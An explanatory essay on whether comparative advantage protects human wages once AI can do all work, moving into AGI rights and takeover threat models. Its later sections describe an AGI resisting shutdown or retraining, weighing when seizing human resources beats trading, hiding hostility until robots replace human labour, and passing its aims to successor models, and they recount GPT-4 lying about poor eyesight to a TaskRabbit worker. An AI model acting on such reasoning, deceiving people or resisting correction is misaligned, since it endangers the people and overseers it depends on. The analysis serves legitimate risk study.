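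A person can be worse than a machine at every job and still be worth hiring. Suppose a machine and a person can each either repair faults in software or translate documents:

| | Repairs per hour | Pages translated per hour | Repairs given up for each page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The machine is ten times as fast as the person at repairs but only twice as fast at translation. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in translation because the machine's lead is smallest there. If the machine's owner needs 20 pages translated, the machine can do it in an hour. The person would take two hours, but that would free the machine to make ten more repairs. The owner therefore gains by paying the person any wage worth less than five repairs an hour. Working alone, the person could make only one repair an hour, so both gain from any wage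 worth between one and five repairs an hour.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies this principle to AI. He accepts that machines may become better than people at everything. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the machine as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the human keeps working as a doctor. Smith thinks this would hold however cheap computing became, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it. Such a society could also afford to pay doctors very well.

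The argument works only if some limit applies to machines but not to people. Computing power is such a limit, since people don't run on chips, but energy isn't, because both need it. Smith uses this to explain what happened to horses when cars arrived. They could still pull things, but they needed city land for stables and human time for their care, and both had become more valuable for other purposes. He thinks chips have their own bottlenecks, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain, and that it might require laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

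### What sets the wage?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages once computers can do all valuable work. His result for any job that computers are already doing follows in two steps:

1. Suppose a computer needs α units of computing to do an hour of a person's work, and each unit costs A. No firm will pay the person more than α × A, because the computer would do the same work for that price.
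2. If the person charges less than α × A, she is cheaper than the computers that firms already use. Firms compete to hire her until her wage reaches α × A.

The wage is therefore the price of a human-equivalent hour, c in the inequality H × c ≤ B. If all programming cost as much per human-equivalent hour as Sumner's translation of Bun, programmers would earn about $27.50 an hour. If a one-kilowatt machine could do their work at the same pace, and firms could rent it at cost, programmers would earn about $1 an hour.

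The same reasoning applies to Smith's doctor. She produces a fifth of what the machine produces, so replacing her takes a fifth of the machine's computing. While the machine can earn $2,000 in engineering, replacing her costs $400 in forgone engineering work, which is more than the $200 her work is worth. But suppose builders add so many chips that the next engineering job is worth only $500. Replacing her then costs $100, so she has to work for $100 or lose her patients.

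Smith and Restrepo therefore disagree mainly about the price of computing. Smith expects the value of computing's best use to rise without limit as society gets richer. In Restrepo's model, computing power is finite at any moment but grows without bound, and its price settles at a constant level. Wages also stop growing, while total output keeps rising with the number of chips.

People's share of income then shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s for a brain, about 10^21 for all present computers and up to 10^54 for computers in the distant future. At 10^16 each, eight billion brains total 8 × 10^25 FLOP/s. By his formula, people would earn at most 44% of all income if computers reached 10^26 FLOP/s, and less than 0.01% if they reached 10^30.

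Workers can still live well on a tiny share of an enormous economy, and Restrepo argues that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Some workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they earned less in the new economy than they could produce in the zone, moving them there would raise total output. Since a competitive market already maximizes output, their average wage can't have fallen. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if land or another resource is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with machines for it.

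### Wages too low to live on

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks land and energy will eventually be scarce in this way. In a simple version of his model, output is

Y = T × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × N^0.1,

where T is the level of technology, L the number of human and machine workers, K the amount of buildings and equipment, and N the amount of land. The exponents are only an example. The wage is what one more worker adds, which is 0.6 × Y ÷ L. If L and K both grow a thousandfold and the amount of land stays the same, output grows about 500-fold, so the wage halves. If machine workers multiply a thousandfold before anyone can build more railways and factories, the wage falls to about 6% of its former level.

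Better technology can offset the fall in wages. In the example where the wage halves, T would have to double to make up for it, which takes about 70 years at 1% a year. Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would make the economy 10^129 times more productive. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal judgements, and the size of the fall depends heavily on how important land is. With the small exponent for land used in the example, even a millionfold increase in workers and equipment would cut wages only to a quarter of their original level.

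Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this outcome. The translator in the first table can always earn up to five repairs an hour, but a repair may buy less and less bread. If the machine rents for $10 an hour, an hour of her work is worth $5. If the rent falls to 20 cents and food prices stay the same, she earns 10 cents and can't feed herself. In an economy without machine workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labor becomes scarcer. Machines would remove that floor, and wages could fall as low as the cost of a machine's energy.

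The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar result much earlier, in a model he announced in 1998. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes that investors build machine workers for as long as each one earns more than it costs to own. The yearly cost of owning one is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the price is falling, because the owner gives up interest and loses resale value. If a machine costs $10,000, interest is 10%, and the price halves every two years (a continuous rate of about 35% a year), owning the machine costs about $4,500 a year. A person who does the same work can't earn more than that. Two years later, when the price has halved, the limit is about $2,250.

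Hanson assumes that manufacturers can make new machine workers as fast as employers want them, so his model leaves out the shortage Smith relies on. He does allow for jobs that customers want only people to do. If those jobs keep a fixed share of spending, wages can rise again as the economy grows.

| Author | Supply of computing power | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Always limited, and by more than energy | They can keep rising |
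| Restrepo | Finite at any moment, but grows without bound | They settle at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker |
| Barnett | Grows faster than other equipment, until land and energy run short | They may fall below subsistence |
| Hanson | Grows as fast as employers want | They fall with the price of computers |

Smith's assumption fits the next few years best. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million of the best agents at once, fewer than the roughly one billion people who work mainly with information. But the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient downloadable models, so people whose work a weaker model could do have less protection.

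Low wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people also have income from investments. Hanson likewise expects owners of land and machines to grow rich. But many people own almost nothing, and those who own shares or land would rely on courts, governments and perhaps the machines to respect their property.

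### Why usefulness isn't safety

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade could keep the peace between people and AGI. Under present law, an AGI would be its developer's property. If its goals differed from the developer's, the developer would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AGI would have a reason to resist. The two would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other quickly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

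Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, much as companies can. People might then trade computing power to an AGI for the cure to a disease. After many such trades, each side would have more to gain from trading again than from fighting. A treaty between people and machines wouldn't prevent a fight, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human labour worth buying for longer than many people think.

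The wage models cast doubt on this last step. Suppose an AGI could gain 40 units by seizing what people own, after subtracting the costs of the fight, or 5 units a year by trading with them. Trade becomes the better choice after eight years, if the AGI can wait that long. But if human work loses half its value each year, the yearly gains from trade are 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and never add up to more than 10, so the AGI would gain more by attacking at once. People could still trade the land and power stations they own, but an AGI that attacked would take those too.

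Let G be the total value of future trade with people, R the value of the resources they hold, and F the expected cost of taking those resources, including the risk of losing. An AGI that cares only about its own gain prefers trade only while

G + F > R.

Comparative advantage shows that G is above zero, but not that it is large. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. When Europeans reached America, trade with the inhabitants could have benefited both sides, but the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that nobody has to trade with people they can force to work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that trade follows if guarantees already protect people, but adds no security if they don't.

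In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives a reason to expect a high F. He argues that wars usually happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, while tall and short people trade and marry without any thought of war. He concludes that machines in the same economy as people would be unlikely to exterminate them. This is plausible if many machines with different owners and aims depend on the same courts and banks. One system that controlled most of the machines would have much less to lose by destroying those institutions.

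### What a field could power

R depends on what machines could do with the resources people use. Yudkowsky counts 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for humanity. That much electricity would run 800 million machine workers at one kilowatt each.

Land makes the comparison worse for people, because crops turn very little sunlight into food. If it takes 2,000 square metres of cropland to feed one person, solar panels averaging 10 watts per square metre would supply 20 kilowatts from the same land, enough for 20 machine workers. Since machines can run day and night, those 20 could do as much work as almost 90 full-time employees.

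At present, this gives nobody much reason to take the field. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8,500 a year per kilowatt, data-centre capacity for 20 one-kilowatt machines costs $170,000 a year. If the field rents for $100 a year, getting it free would save less than 0.1%, and desert land would work just as well. If the other costs fell a thousandfold, to $170 a year, the rent would be more than a third of the total. Cheaper computing can therefore weaken people's position both by lowering the value of their work and by making their land more valuable to someone else.

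### Who repairs the power station?

Machines depend on people most for manual work, such as mining copper, repairing power lines, installing servers and keeping chip factories running. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to keep employing people for jobs such as maintaining data centres.

In Restrepo's long-run result, machines no longer need people. He classes energy production and infrastructure upkeep as bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing. He concludes that computers will eventually do every type of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. But he assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the work requires. Barnett's definition of AGI also includes physical tasks. Neither of them shows when robots will be able to do this physical work well enough.

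The price of a robot may be a smaller obstacle than its ability. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid household robot, at $20,000. An employee could remotely steer Neo through chores it hadn't learned. If such a robot lasted for 6,000 hours of work, it would cost $3.33 an hour, or about $4.30 with a kilowatt of computing. At a quarter of a person's speed, that becomes about $17 for each human-equivalent hour, before repairs. This is less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's $25 threshold, but more than the US minimum wage. If an employee has to steer the robot the whole time, it doesn't replace any labour. The price of a household robot is also weak evidence of what machines that could maintain a power station would cost.

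A system without a body can pay people to act for it. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model, with help from its testers, got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude could email staff at Andon Labs, which helped run the experiment, and have them restock the shelves for an hourly fee. Researchers arranged both tests and the tasks were small, but the tests show that a model can get people to do things for it and that a worker may not know who the employer is.

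### Restraint or delay?

A hostile system that wanted to keep running would have good reason not to kill everyone while it still needed human labor. Even if the electricity stayed on and only 5% of its chips failed each year, it would lose 40% of them in ten years, with nobody to make new ones. But power stations would run out of fuel or break down much sooner. Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse. Workers who knew they were serving such a system could therefore harm it by refusing to work.

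This dependence gives no protection against fraud, blackmail or a seizure of power that leaves workers in their jobs. Dictators also rely on engineers and farmers, and they stay in power by paying some people and frightening others. A system also wouldn't need everyone, and its need for some workers doesn't protect the rest. As an illustration, if 50 million people could keep its power stations, mines and chip factories going, and another 450 million could feed, house and care for them, it would need about 6% of humanity.

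A hostile system could also behave well and wait while people built the robots that would end its dependence on them. Firms have an ordinary commercial reason to build robots that can repair machines and make more robots. If there were a million capable robots and the number doubled each year, there would be about a billion after ten years.

If the robots took ten years to be ready, people would have time to inspect AI systems and decide which jobs humans should keep, though a system that behaved well throughout would give them little warning. Waiting would also be risky for the system, because developers replace their models often. A model that expected to be replaced within a year would have to act while it still needed people, or find a way to pass its aims on to its successors.
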